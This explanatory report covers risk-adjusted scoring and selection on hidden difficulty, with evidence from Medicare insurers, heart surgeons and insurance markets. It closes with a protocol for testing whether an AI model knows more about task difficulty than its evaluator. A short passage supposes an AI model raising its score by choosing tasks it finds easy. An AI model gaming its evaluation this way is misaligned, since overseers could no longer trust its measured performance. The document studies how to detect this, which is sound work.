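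The result depends on how much costs vary among people with cancer. If the two cancer types cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the better formula reduces the overpayment from 3 to 2.5. In real data, costs vary more among people with high predicted costs, so a formula that pays well for sick people also gives insurers more opportunity to select among them. Thomas Scully, who ran the agency that administers Medicare from 2001 to 2003, explained why insurers now look for expensive patients: "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000."

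In the same example, raising all payments by 20% stops the selection. The plan would earn 3.4 by attracting one person in remission, but 4.8 by accepting one person of each type without screening. The government would then pay 28.8 for care that costs 24.

Extra features can also give insurers more diagnoses to record to raise their payments. In 2024 Medicare began phasing in a formula meant to be less sensitive to this. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied it to 2021 data and found that private plans' average risk scores were 5.8% lower than under the old formula.

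Better formulas have not ended selection in the Netherlands, where private insurers compete under risk adjustment. Van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam (2023), in *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets*, report strong signs that Dutch insurers still try to attract healthy people.

### Changing what the score measures

An evaluator could also compare patients' outcomes with how they would have done untreated, instead of with an average agent's outcomes. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes scoring health-care providers this way and adding up the benefit across patients instead of averaging it. A surgeon would then lower their score by turning away a frail patient whose risk of death is 30% with surgery and 60% without it.

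But the evaluator has to estimate the untreated risk from the record, and the provider may know better. Suppose a patient's record suggests a 40% risk without surgery, the surgeon can see that it is really 20%, and surgery would reduce it to 15%. The operation would appear to cut the risk by 25 percentage points when it really cuts it by 5. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from private information, and the limit depends on how much more the provider knows than the evaluator. Their score gives providers better incentives, but it is still vulnerable to private knowledge.

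### Selection under a "perfect" risk score

The selection described so far depends on facts or patterns that the risk model misses. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016) show in *Beyond Statistics* that selection can persist even when the model misses nothing. They argue that medical spending depends on the insurance contract as well as on health, and that some people respond to the contract more than others.

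In their model, a person's medical spending is

$$m = \lambda + \omega(1-c)$$

where $\lambda$ is the care the person would buy even without insurance, $c$ is the share of the bill that the person pays, and $\omega$ is the extra care the person would use if it were free. Imagine two people who each cost $10,000 a year under a public plan that covers everything. Ann has a $\lambda$ of $9,000 and an $\omega$ of $1,000. Bob has a $\lambda$ of $6,000 and an $\omega$ of $4,000. A risk model fitted to the public plan correctly predicts $10,000 for both.

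Now suppose a private plan can refuse to pay for the extra care. Ann would cost it $9,000 and Bob $6,000, but the government pays it $10,000 for each, so the plan would much rather enroll Bob. Bob, however, has more to lose by leaving the public plan. In the model, people value the extra care at half its cost, so it is worth $2,000 to Bob and $500 to Ann.

The plan can solve this by passing on part of the savings. Suppose it keeps $1,000 and returns the rest as a rebate. Bob would get $3,000 for giving up care worth $2,000 to him, so he joins. Ann would get nothing for giving up care worth $500 to her, so she stays where she is. The plan doesn't need to tell them apart, because they sort themselves.

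The evaluator would need to know how each person's spending would change under the private plan. More data on spending under the public plan wouldn't help, since the prediction for that plan is already perfect. Some of this selection is also useful. Bob's move avoids more unnecessary care than anyone else's would, much as patients with a valve defect gain from going to a specialist.

Einav and colleagues used 3.7 million person-years of data from Medicare's drug insurance, covering 2007 to 2009, to look for differences in how people respond to price. Once a person's drug spending for the year passed a threshold, their share of the price jumped from 34 to 93 cents in the dollar on average. Many people stopped buying at the threshold. They tended to be younger and healthier, and were more often male. Medicare's risk scores rose smoothly through the threshold and did not reflect this difference.

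In a simulation with the price jump removed, many people's places in the spending ranking changed. Only 32% of those between the 75th and 80th percentiles stayed in that band. This is good evidence that people respond differently to the same contract. Einav and colleagues say they have shown only that insurers could exploit this difference.

A similar problem could arise with AI models. If a developer fits a risk model to one AI model's results and uses it to score a newer AI model, the predictions could be wrong for the newer model even if they were perfect for the older one. The newer model could then raise its score by choosing the kinds of task at which it has improved most.

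### Other reasons to avoid hard cases

An agent may avoid hard cases even without private knowledge. Dranove and colleagues list private knowledge as one of three reasons published death rates could lead surgeons and hospitals to select patients. The other two are that weak providers can make their weakness harder to detect by treating healthy patients, and that providers may dislike risk.

A weak surgeon can hide by treating low-risk patients if skill matters more for sick ones. Suppose an average surgeon loses 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk ones, while a weak surgeon loses 2.2% and 15%. With 200 high-risk patients, the weak surgeon can expect 30 deaths against a predicted 20, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance. With 200 low-risk patients, the weak surgeon can expect 4.4 deaths against a predicted 4, which nobody could distinguish from an average surgeon's results.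 The weak surgeon can select low-risk patients from their records alone.

Risk aversion can affect even an average surgeon whose predictions are all correct. The number of deaths typically varies by about 1.4 either side of the expected 2 among 100 low-risk patients, and by about 3 either side of the expected 10 among 100 high-risk patients. A surgeon who fears landing at the bottom of a published ranking more than they value landing at the top may therefore prefer the low-risk patients.

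This argument holds if the evaluator scores surgeons by the difference between actual and expected deaths. If the score is instead the ratio of actual to expected deaths, its typical variation is 0.7 with the low-risk patients and 0.3 with the high-risk ones, so a surgeon who wants a stable ratio should prefer sicker patients.

Better data on patients would reduce selection based on private knowledge, but it would do little about the other two motives. The motives also lead to different choices. A weak or nervous surgeon avoids patients who look sick on paper, whereas a surgeon with private knowledge may accept a patient with an alarming record, knowing that the patient is healthier than it suggests. If surgeons start operating on patients with healthier records after a state publishes death rates, that alone doesn't show they are using private knowledge. Stronger evidence would be that the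 patients they accept do better than their records predict, and would have done so with an average surgeon.

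## Evidence from Medicare insurers and heart surgeons

In 2004 Medicare began to base its payments to private insurers on their members' diagnoses. Insurers could still attract some people rather than others in most of the ways they had before, so the reform tested the effect of better risk adjustment when agents can still select. Economists disagree about the result. Heart surgery provides another test, because New York and Pennsylvania began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for it in the early 1990s and no other state published anything as detailed.

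### Medicare's new formula

Before 2004, Medicare's payment to a private plan for each member depended mainly on the member's age, sex, county and a few other personal characteristics. The new formula added about 70 disease categories. Medicare phased it in, giving it a weight of 30% in 2004, 50% in 2005, 75% in 2006 and 100% from 2007.

Brown and colleagues used their three-patient example to predict the effect of the better formula. The plan stops trying to enroll the healthy person and instead tries to enroll the one whose cancer is in remission. Its members then have higher risk scores than before, but they cost less than their scores predict. If the plan had kept its old members, the overpayment would have fallen from 3 to zero.

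The prediction was hard to test because private plans didn't report their members' medical costs. Brown and colleagues therefore studied people while they were still in traditional Medicare, using a national survey of about 11,000 enrollees a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to medical bills. They compared people who joined a private plan the following year with people who stayed. They also applied the new formula to diagnoses from before the reform to calculate the risk scores people would have had then.

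Before the reform, joiners cost $2,847 a year less than stayers. Their risk scores were also 0.305 lower, on a scale where the average person scores about 1. Each point went with about $9,900 of spending, so the lower scores accounted for the whole gap in cost. After the reform, joiners' scores rose by 0.106 relative to stayers', which should have raised their relative costs by about $1,050, but those costs didn't rise. Joiners now cost about $1,200 less than joiners with the same risk scores had before the reform, as the example predicts. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from almost nothing to about $2,400.

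The prediction depends on costs varying more among sick people than among healthy ones. A plan could make at most about $3,500 on a person with a risk score of 0.5. Among people with a score of 5, it could make more than $9,000 per person if it avoided the costliest tenth. Sick people were not especially profitable on average. The new formula overpaid by about $900 for people between the 75th and 99th percentiles of risk scores and underpaid by nearly $6,000 for those in the top 1%. A plan therefore had much more to gain from choosing carefully among sick people than from recruiting them in general.

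These results don't show whether the government overpaid by more or less than before. The old formula ignored health, so much of the $2,847 gap was probably overpayment, and a gap of about $1,000 under the new formula could have been an improvement. Brown and colleagues therefore estimated overpayments in two other ways. By one estimate, the overpayment rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for people who joined after the reform and fell by $700 for the larger group who had joined earlier. This estimate depends on assumptions about what Medicare would have paid without the reform, and its error bands are large.

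The other estimate uses deaths, which the survey recorded for everyone. Members of private plans were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare. The old formula's score accounted for about three-quarters of this gap before the reform, while the new formula's score accounted for less than 30% afterwards. Brown and colleagues convert the difference into $317 of extra overpayment per person. Their 2011 draft reported that overpayments rose, reaching $30 billion in 2006. The published version concludes only that there is no evidence of a net fall.

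The best evidence that insurers knew which people would cost less than their risk scores predicted comes from a category of the formula that combines breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. Breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer, so the formula overpaid for most women in the category. After the reform, women in the category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Brown and colleagues then split each of the ten largest disease categories by sex. The groups with the largest overpayments were more likely to join after the reform, but not before it.

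This pattern is hard to explain by a general preference among healthy people for private plans. The error arises because Medicare's formula includes both sex and the cancer category but adds up their effects separately. The government could have removed this advantage by using its own records better, so the pattern isn't evidence that insurers had private knowledge about individual patients.

Selection can also feed back into the formula, because Medicare fits it to people in traditional Medicare. Suppose a disease category has equal numbers of patients costing 6 and 13, and half of the cheaper ones move to private plans. The average cost of those who remain rises from 9.5 to about 10.7, and the payment rises to match when Medicare next refits the formula. The overpayment for each cheaper patient then grows from 3.5 to about 4.7. Brown and colleagues warn that refitting will make overpricing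 worse in this way.

### A larger sample

*How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse, Price and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison of joiners and stayers on a random fifth of Medicare claims. Medicare Advantage is the official name for the private plans. Newhouse was a director of Aetna, which sells these plans. The table compares the survey that Brown and colleagues used with the larger claims sample.

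| | Survey | Claims sample |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined a private plan | About 1,500 | About 980,000 |
| Who is included | Nearly all enrollees | People who qualified by age, were not on Medicaid and did not live in institutions |
| Joiners' cost compared with stayers with the same risk score, before the reform | $172 more (no clear difference) | $284 less |
| The same comparison after the reform | $1,046 less (joined 2004–2006) | $320 less (joined 2007–2011) |

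In the claims sample, selection among people with the same risk score was about the same before the reform as after it took full effect. But the old formula had adjusted for little more than age and sex, and after that adjustment, joiners before the reform cost $1,964 less than stayers. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that Medicare had removed most of the selection, leaving about $320.

They partly credit another rule change. Until 2006, members could leave a private plan at the end of any month, so someone with a new diagnosis could return to traditional Medicare almost at once. From 2006, Medicare locked members into their plans for the last six months of the year, and it later extended this period. The study can't separate this rule's effect from the formula's.

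The two sets of data conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Newhouse and colleagues also found that people who joined in 2004–2006 cost unusually little for their risk scores, but they discount those years because the old formula still determined part of the payment. A patient who cost little for someone with an expensive disease might therefore still have lost the plan money.

The three-patient example gives some support to this objection, but only for 2004. With that year's 30% weight on the new formula, the plan would earn 1.1 by attracting the healthy person and 0.45 by attracting the person in remission. With the 50% weight of 2005, it would earn 0.5 from the healthy person and 0.75 from the person in remission, so it would prefer the person in remission. In the claims sample, selection rose most among people who joined in 2005 and 2006, which fits with plans responding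 to the new formula.

The years after 2006 are harder to interpret. Brown and colleagues ended their analysis in 2006 because Medicare was raising payments across the board. By 2007–2009 it was paying plans 13–14% more than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare, even without any selection. A plan that makes money on nearly everyone has less reason to be choosy about its members. Selection could therefore have fallen because members were locked in or because plans were overpaid, and neither study shows which mattered more.

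Newhouse and colleagues suspect that patients cause much of the selection that remains. People with more diagnoses see more doctors, and private plans restrict which doctors their members can use. The most expensive patients with a given disease may therefore prefer traditional Medicare, whatever insurers do. More than half of the people who left private plans came back within a year, perhaps because they had left to use a surgeon outside the plan's network. Most insurers also don't employ the doctors who see their members, so they would find it hard to select among patients with the same disease.

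Other studies from the same group looked at all members instead of new ones. *New Risk-Adjustment System Was Associated With Reduced Favorable Selection in Medicare Advantage* (McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse, 2012) compared self-reported health and use of care. In 2001–2003, the share of people who rated their health fair or poor was over 20% lower in private plans than in traditional Medicare. By 2006–2007 it was 5% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap in use of medical services shrank from about 18% to 8%.

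This is good evidence that private plans stopped avoiding sick people in general. It is much weaker evidence about selection on hidden difficulty, because plans in the three-patient example also enrol sicker people after the reform. The people in McWilliams and colleagues' data could have become sicker on average and still have cost less than their risk scores predicted.

Newhouse and colleagues also describe an insurer whose profit margins varied by 160 percentage points across 48 groups of diagnoses. Its members were spread across those groups in almost exactly the same proportions as people in traditional Medicare. The insurer apparently did not select for profitable diseases, even though it could identify them from its own accounts. These data cannot show whether it attracted the cheaper patients within each disease.

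### Members who leave

Studies of people joining private plans miss any selection that happens after they join. *Service-Level Selection*, by Park, Basu and colleagues, found that the new formula made plans less likely to avoid high-cost people at enrollment, but that more high-cost members then left. These members cost more than others whose records showed them to be equally ill. When they returned to traditional Medicare, the government took on their costs again, which the paper estimates saved the plans $5.2 billion.

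They trace the departures to copayments, the fees that members pay when they use a service. Between 2001–2003 and 2007–2009, plans raised copayments more for the services that unprofitable members needed than for other services. People who were unhappy with these costs were also more likely to leave. As with subsidized health club memberships, a plan can do this without knowing anything about individual members.

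Some members may have left private plans for reasons unrelated to the insurers' strategy. In the survey data, people in poor health were less satisfied with private plans even before the reform, and only those in excellent health rated private plans above traditional Medicare. But a long-standing dislike of restrictions can't easily explain why copayments rose most for particular services after the formula changed, so Park and colleagues provide better evidence of deliberate selection than a simple comparison of healthy and sick members would. Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the people who left plans were sicker than those who had stayed in traditional Medicare, and that omitting them makes their own conclusion somewhat optimistic.

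### How much selection remains

The latest official estimate is in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. It projects that in 2026 favourable selection will raise payments to private plans by about 11%, or $57 billion, above what their members would have cost in traditional Medicare. The plans' more thorough recording of diagnoses will add another $22 billion. After an offset of $3 billion, the total excess will be $76 billion.

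Favourable selection here means that members would have cost less than their risk scores predict even if they had stayed in traditional Medicare, so it excludes savings from a plan's own management of care. MedPAC finds an effect of roughly 9–11% in every year since 2015, much larger than the $320 in the earlier claims sample, which was about 4.5% of average spending. The two figures cover different people and use different methods, so the difference doesn't prove that selection has grown. Brown and colleagues report that MedPAC, using records of all enrollees, found nearly the same amount of selection in 2007 and 2008 as their own study found in 2004–2006, which is evidence against the view that the problem had mostly gone away by then.

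Medicare's newest formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, has reduced the total excess from 21% to a projected 14%. Nearly all of this fall comes from how the formula treats the recording of diagnoses. MedPAC's data on selection end in 2023, and its later figures are projections, so nobody yet knows whether the new formula has changed selection.

Estimates of selection are sensitive to how researchers infer costs for private-plan members without earlier traditional Medicare bills. Only about a third of members came from traditional Medicare and have such bills. In *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026) used private plans' records of the services members received and priced each service at traditional Medicare's rates. They estimated selection at 4.9–5.8% for 2020–2022. When they tried to reproduce MedPAC's earlier method,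 they got 8.2–8.8%.

All the researchers work for Humana, an insurer that would lose money if Medicare cut payments to correct for selection. Their method uses direct information about the other two-thirds of members, which MedPAC's lacks. A serious weakness is that private plans may manage care or record diagnoses differently for the two groups. Bozzi and colleagues also mention a University of Southern California estimate of 14.4%. Even Humana's own estimate is well above zero after more than twenty years of improvements to the formula.

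A better risk model would probably remove only part of the overpayment from selection. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated selection against Medicare's formula and against their machine-learning model, which predicts costs much more accurately. Their model reduced the overpayment by 16–21%, depending on how strong they assumed selection to be.

None of these totals measures what insurers privately know. MedPAC lists several possible causes, including unrecorded differences in health, people's willingness to see a doctor, and benefits that put off unprofitable members, and says the available data often can't separate them. For example, a person who avoids doctors and dislikes paying premiums may choose a cheap private plan without the insurer knowing this or doing anything to attract them. The government still overpays, even though the insurer has not selected anyone.

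### Heart surgeons' published death rates

New York released death rates for bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania released both in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues compared changes in these two states with changes in the rest of the country, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994.

The study followed two groups of patients. One was everyone who had bypass surgery, a group that surgeons can shape by turning people away. The other was everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so publishing surgeons' results should not affect who has one. The second group therefore shows what happened to patients whom surgeons might have refused. The study measured how sick patients were by their hospital spending in the year before admission.

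| Change in patients' earlier hospital spending, 1990–1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% |
| All heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients as a group became healthier in the two states that published results. After allowing for other differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimate that, because of publication, bypass patients had used about 4–5% less hospital care before their surgery.

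Among heart attack patients, the share who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients did not get more bypass surgery, and their rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from a base of 8.8%.

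The sicker patients also did worse afterwards. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but in another it did not clearly change. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 4%, but the rise was not statistically significant when the comparison was limited to neighbouring states. Dranove and colleagues conclude that publication did more harm than good, at least in its first few years.

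Dranove and colleagues cite a 1996 survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the published results. In the same survey, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found that publication had little effect on decisions. The 1996 answers at least indicate that the selection came partly from surgeons and not just from patients.

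Some of the change was useful sorting of patients between hospitals. Non-teaching hospitals began treating much healthier bypass patients, whose earlier hospital spending was about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals stayed about as sick as before, and those hospitals also received sicker heart attack patients. If teaching hospitals are better at treating difficult cases, patients gain from going there. The better sorting could come from patients and their doctors using the published results, as well as from other hospitals turning people away.

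The study provides strong evidence of selection but only weak evidence of private knowledge. Patients' earlier hospital stays are on record, and surgeons who were less skilled or afraid of bad luck might avoid patients with such stays even if a formula predicted their risk correctly. Private knowledge could still have contributed. A formula might include whether a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is, so a surgeon who can see the severity could avoid the worst cases. Testing this would require comparing patients with the same predicted risk under the states' own formulas, which Dranove and colleagues did not do.

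Earlier studies of New York had concluded that publication greatly improved care. One found that New York's death rate within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 0.7 percentage points more than the rate elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues similarly found that, among bypass patients alone, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attributed the fall to surgeons operating on healthier people, not to better surgery.

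The selection visible in the data can't explain the fall in deaths, however, because the death rate fell by about a percentage point even among bypass patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Either surgeons were choosing patients who were healthier in ways that Medicare's records didn't show, or the surgery really had improved.

The results for heart attack patients don't rule out better surgery. Only about 13% of those patients had a bypass, so a one-percentage-point drop in their death rate would lower the rate for the whole group by about 0.13 points, which is too small for the study to detect. Surgeons may have become both better at operating and more reluctant to operate on sicker patients.

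## How to test whether an agent knows more than the risk model

To test for private knowledge, the evaluator takes cases that the risk model rates as similar and checks whether the agent's view of them still predicts their outcomes. The study of heart surgeons did not make this comparison.

Comparing the agent's accuracy with the risk model's is simpler but can give the wrong answer. Alur and colleagues had data on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Emergency doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% of all the patients turned out to need it. If a correct decision means admitting a patient who needs it or sending home one who doesn't, the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

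The doctors had good reason to admit patients when in doubt. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, while the more accurate rule would have admitted only 73%. But even a fairer comparison would not show whether the doctors had information missing from the rule, because a poor forecaster can still have private knowledge.

### Swapping decisions between similar patients

Alur and colleagues' procedure, ExpertTest, works in four steps:

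1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the agent's predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the agent's two predictions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and work out how often the shuffled predictions have fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

If the agent knows nothing useful beyond the record, a swap is as likely to reduce the errors as to increase them. If the real predictions beat almost all the shuffled ones, the agent must be using information outside the record to tell the cases apart.

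Suppose there are 100 pairs of patients. In 94 of them, either the doctor made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome, so swapping the two decisions wouldn't change the number of errors. In each of the other six, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them needed to be in hospital. The doctor admitted that patient in five of the six pairs.

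Shuffling turns these pairs into six coin tosses. All six come out right with probability 1/64, and exactly five with probability 6/64. Since half of the ties count against the doctor, the shuffled predictions win with probability

$$\frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{64} = \frac{4}{64} \approx 6\%$$

A five-to-one split is weak evidence that the doctor knows more than the record. Alur and colleagues got this split with 100 pairs, and the evidence became much stronger as they added more pairs.

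| Pairs | Doctor admitted the right patient | Doctor admitted the wrong patient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | Below 0.001 |

In the tests with up to 1,000 pairs, both patients in every pair had identical values on all nine features of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, so no formula based on those values could have told them apart. Because the score puts some laboratory results into broad bands, a doctor could have gained an advantage just by reading the exact figures. However, Alur and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the features.

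A more serious doubt is that the decision to admit a patient could partly cause the outcome it seems to predict. Patients counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment in hospital, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days, and admitting a patient makes urgent treatment in hospital more likely. This is less of a problem because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and because the data included patients who came back. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for predictions that affect outcomes, but the effect would have to be large to produce a split of 66 to 4.

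Exact matches become scarce when there are many features. Alur and colleagues prove that, with $L$ pairs, $K$ shuffles and a threshold of $\alpha$, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$\alpha + \left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^L\right] + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the odds of a swap in the worst-matched pair differ from 50–50 for an agent who knows only the record. If the matches are exact, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the middle term disappears. But with 1,000 pairs, if $\varepsilon$ is even 0.0001, that term adds almost 10 percentage points to the limit on the risk of a false alarm. The real risk may be much lower, but the guarantee is no longer much use.

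One solution is to pair cases by the risk model's prediction, which is a single number. The test then detects an agent that uses the recorded features better than the model does, as well as one that has extra information. An evaluator worried about selection will often want to detect both.

### Adding the agent's view to the risk model

Another approach is to add the agent's view to the risk model as a feature and see whether the predictions improve. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020) did this in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, using data on 22,631 patients who had surgery during one week in 2017 at 274 hospitals in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Of these patients, 317 died in hospital within 30 days. Before each operation, the surgical team estimated the patient's risk of death by choosing one of six bands, from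 under 1% to over 50%. The best of the three published formulas in the study was the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT).

Wong and colleagues compared the predictions by their *discrimination*. This is the probability that a predictor gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

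Among the 17,845 patients whose teams had not used a risk formula, 188 of whom died, SORT scored 0.90, the clinicians 0.89, and the two combined 0.92. Adding the clinicians' view to SORT reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order from 10% to 8%, an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). A test that only compared the clinicians with SORT would have missed this improvement because their scores were nearly equal.

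The combined model was a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_{\text{team}} + \beta_2 X_{\text{SORT}}$$

where $R$ is the probability of death. The team's estimate still predicted deaths strongly with SORT in the model. Take two patients to whom SORT gives a 1% risk. The combined model puts the risk at 0.17% if the team had said "under 1%", and at 3.6% if the team had said "5.1–10%".

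That gap probably exaggerates what the teams knew. For the middle half of patients, SORT's estimates ran from 0.2% to 1.6%. Moving across that range should multiply the odds of death by about eight, but the combined model raises them by only 6%, because it uses SORT's percentage instead of its log odds. The model then attributes to the team's estimate differences in risk that were already present in SORT's. The rise in discrimination is better evidence, because discrimination depends only on how a predictor ranks patients, and SORT's ranking scored just 0.90.

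Wong and colleagues say clinicians may be considering frailty, the severity of other illnesses and the technical difficulty of the operation. A better formula could include some of these factors. The study may also understate what the teams knew, because a team that expected trouble might have arranged intensive care and prevented the patient's death.

An agent's estimates can be badly wrong on average and still contain private knowledge about which cases are easier. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023) asked intensive-care staff to estimate 961 patients' chances of surviving 28 days. When staff put the chance between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher than they estimated. Yet their discrimination, or how well they ranked survivors above non-survivors, was 0.74–0.78,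 compared with 0.67–0.72 for models using 62 objective markers.

To show how staff estimates and a standard severity score could be used together, Boeck and colleagues grouped patients by the estimates and found that the score separated them further, which shows that the score adds to what staff know. To test for private knowledge, an evaluator would have to group patients by the score and see whether the staff's estimates separated patients within those groups.

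### What insurance customers' choices reveal

Economists have developed similar tests for insurance, where customers may know more about their own risks than the insurer does. The customer is the agent, and the insurer's pricing formula takes the place of the risk model. The best-known test, from *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanie, 2000), checks whether, among customers with the same priced features, those who buy more cover also make more claims. It uses the customer's choice of cover, rather than a stated prediction, as the signal of what the customer knows.

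*Testing for Asymmetric Information with Neural Networks* (Maliar and Salanié, 2022) gives figures for 6,330 French drivers who had held a licence for a year or less. Liability cover was compulsory, and comprehensive cover also paid for damage to the driver's own car.

| | No at-fault claim | At least one at-fault claim | Share with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cover only | 3,695 | 301 | 7.5% |
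| Comprehensive cover | 2,202 | 132 | 5.7% |

Drivers with more cover made fewer claims than drivers with less, but the two groups also differed in other ways. For instance, drivers of older cars were less likely to buy comprehensive cover. A proper test has to compare drivers who share the features the insurer uses to set prices, but the nine main features have over 2.5 million possible combinations, about 400 for every driver in the sample.

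Chiappori and Salanie used statistical models to predict each driver's choice of cover and chance of a claim. They then checked whether drivers who bought more cover than predicted also claimed more than predicted. They also grouped drivers by a few yes-or-no features and looked for the same link within each group. They found no correlation.

That result doesn't prove that drivers had no private knowledge. Finkelstein and Poterba (2006), in *Testing for Adverse Selection with "Unused Observables"*, explain that differences in caution can hide it. Suppose that, among customers who pay the same price, demand for cover and claims depend on private risk $Z_1$ and caution $Z_2$:

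$$\text{cover} = \pi_1 Z_1 + \pi_2 Z_2 \qquad \text{claims} = \rho_1 Z_1 - \rho_2 Z_2$$

All four weights are positive, because cautious people buy more insurance but have fewer accidents. If risk and caution are unrelated, the covariance between cover and claims is

$$\pi_1\rho_1\mathrm{Var}(Z_1) - \pi_2\rho_2\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)$$

The correlation between coverage and claims can be zero or negative even when customers know their own risks and act on them. It can also be positive when customers have no private knowledge, because people with full cover may drive less carefully and so make more claims. The review *Testing for Adverse Selection* reports that studies have found the correlation in some insurance markets but not in others.

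Inferring what an agent knows from the cases it accepts is open to the same two errors. An agent that works harder on the cases it chose will seem to have known that they were easy. An agent that enjoys a challenge may knowingly accept hard cases.

Finkelstein and Poterba's test avoids the problem of caution. They look for a fact about customers that the insurer doesn't use to set prices but that predicts both how much insurance customers buy and how much they cost the insurer. Their example is British annuities, which pay an income for life, so customers who live longer cost the insurer more. In the 1990s, a large insurer knew its customers' postcodes but set prices by age and sex.

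Finkelstein and Poterba used records of 52,824 customers to estimate that a 65-year-old man from an area with an average level of education had a 10.7% chance of dying within five years. The chance was 9.7% in an area one standard deviation more educated. Customers also bought annuities about 0.1–0.2% larger for each standard deviation increase in their area's education.

The insurer was therefore attracting slightly more business from people who would cost it more than its prices allowed for. But this doesn't show that customers were thinking about how long they would live, since people in such areas may buy larger annuities simply because they are richer. Failing to find such a fact also proves little, because the relevant one may be missing from the data. British insurers later began using postcodes to set prices.

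### Asking people what they expect

The most direct test is to ask people for their predictions. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) used a survey that asked older Americans questions such as how likely they were to move into a nursing home within five years. Hendren checked whether their answers still predicted what happened once he controlled for the health and other information that insurers use to set prices.

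Hendren found evidence of private knowledge among people whom long-term care insurers would refuse to cover, such as those who had had a stroke. Someone in that position may know whether their children will look after them, which an insurer would struggle to find out. Among people who could buy insurance, Hendren found no clear evidence of it. This may explain why studies of long-term care insurance had found no link between cover and claims, since the people with private knowledge could not buy a policy.

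The test doesn't require accurate or even honest answers. Many people answered 0, 50 or 100%, which were probably not their exact beliefs. If everyone subtracted their true estimate from 100 before answering, the answers would predict the outcome just as well, except that higher answers would indicate a lower probability.

The answers also give a lower limit on how much people know. If the answers contain nothing beyond what people know, the predicted risk for people with the same record and answer is the average of their true risks. Averaging can narrow the spread of risks but can't widen it. Likewise, if an evaluator uses a signal to estimate $s$, the standard deviation of hidden difficulty, the true value is probably at least as large as the estimate.

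Knowing who will do well is different from knowing who will benefit most. *Screening (and creaming?) applicants to job training programs* (Bell and Orr, 2002) studied seven state-run American programmes that trained welfare recipients to be home health aides. Staff chose the most able applicants, judged both by recorded traits and by traits missing from the data. Their choices did not systematically change how much the training helped. If the government had scored the programmes on their trainees' later success, adjusted for recorded traits, this selection would have raised the scores without making the training more useful.

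### A protocol for an AI model

A developer can test an AI model more cleanly than a health department can test a surgeon, because the developer can choose which tasks the model attempts and run many copies of it. The developer should start by recording more than one difficulty signal for each task. It can ask the model for its probability of success and whether it would accept the task if the result counted towards its score. It can also record a reading of the model's internal activations if it has access to them.

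The developer should record the signals after the model has seen the task but before it starts work. If the model can abandon the task later, the developer should record them again at the last point where it can. A forecast made when the work is nearly finished may be very accurate, but a model that can no longer back out can't use it to select tasks.

The model should then attempt every task, including those it would have declined. One copy can give the forecast while another, which hasn't seen the forecast, attempts the task. This keeps forecasting from changing how hard the model tries.

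The developer needs to test the signals against two risk models. One is the formula it uses for scoring, since the agent can exploit any weakness in it. The other is the best outside predictor it can build from the same information. If the agent's advantage disappears against the stronger predictor, the developer can solve the problem by adopting that predictor. The developer should fit both risk models on separate tasks, using results from the same version of the AI model.

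If $p$ is the risk model's predicted chance of success, $S$ the signal and $q$ the chance of success given both, a simple test is to fit

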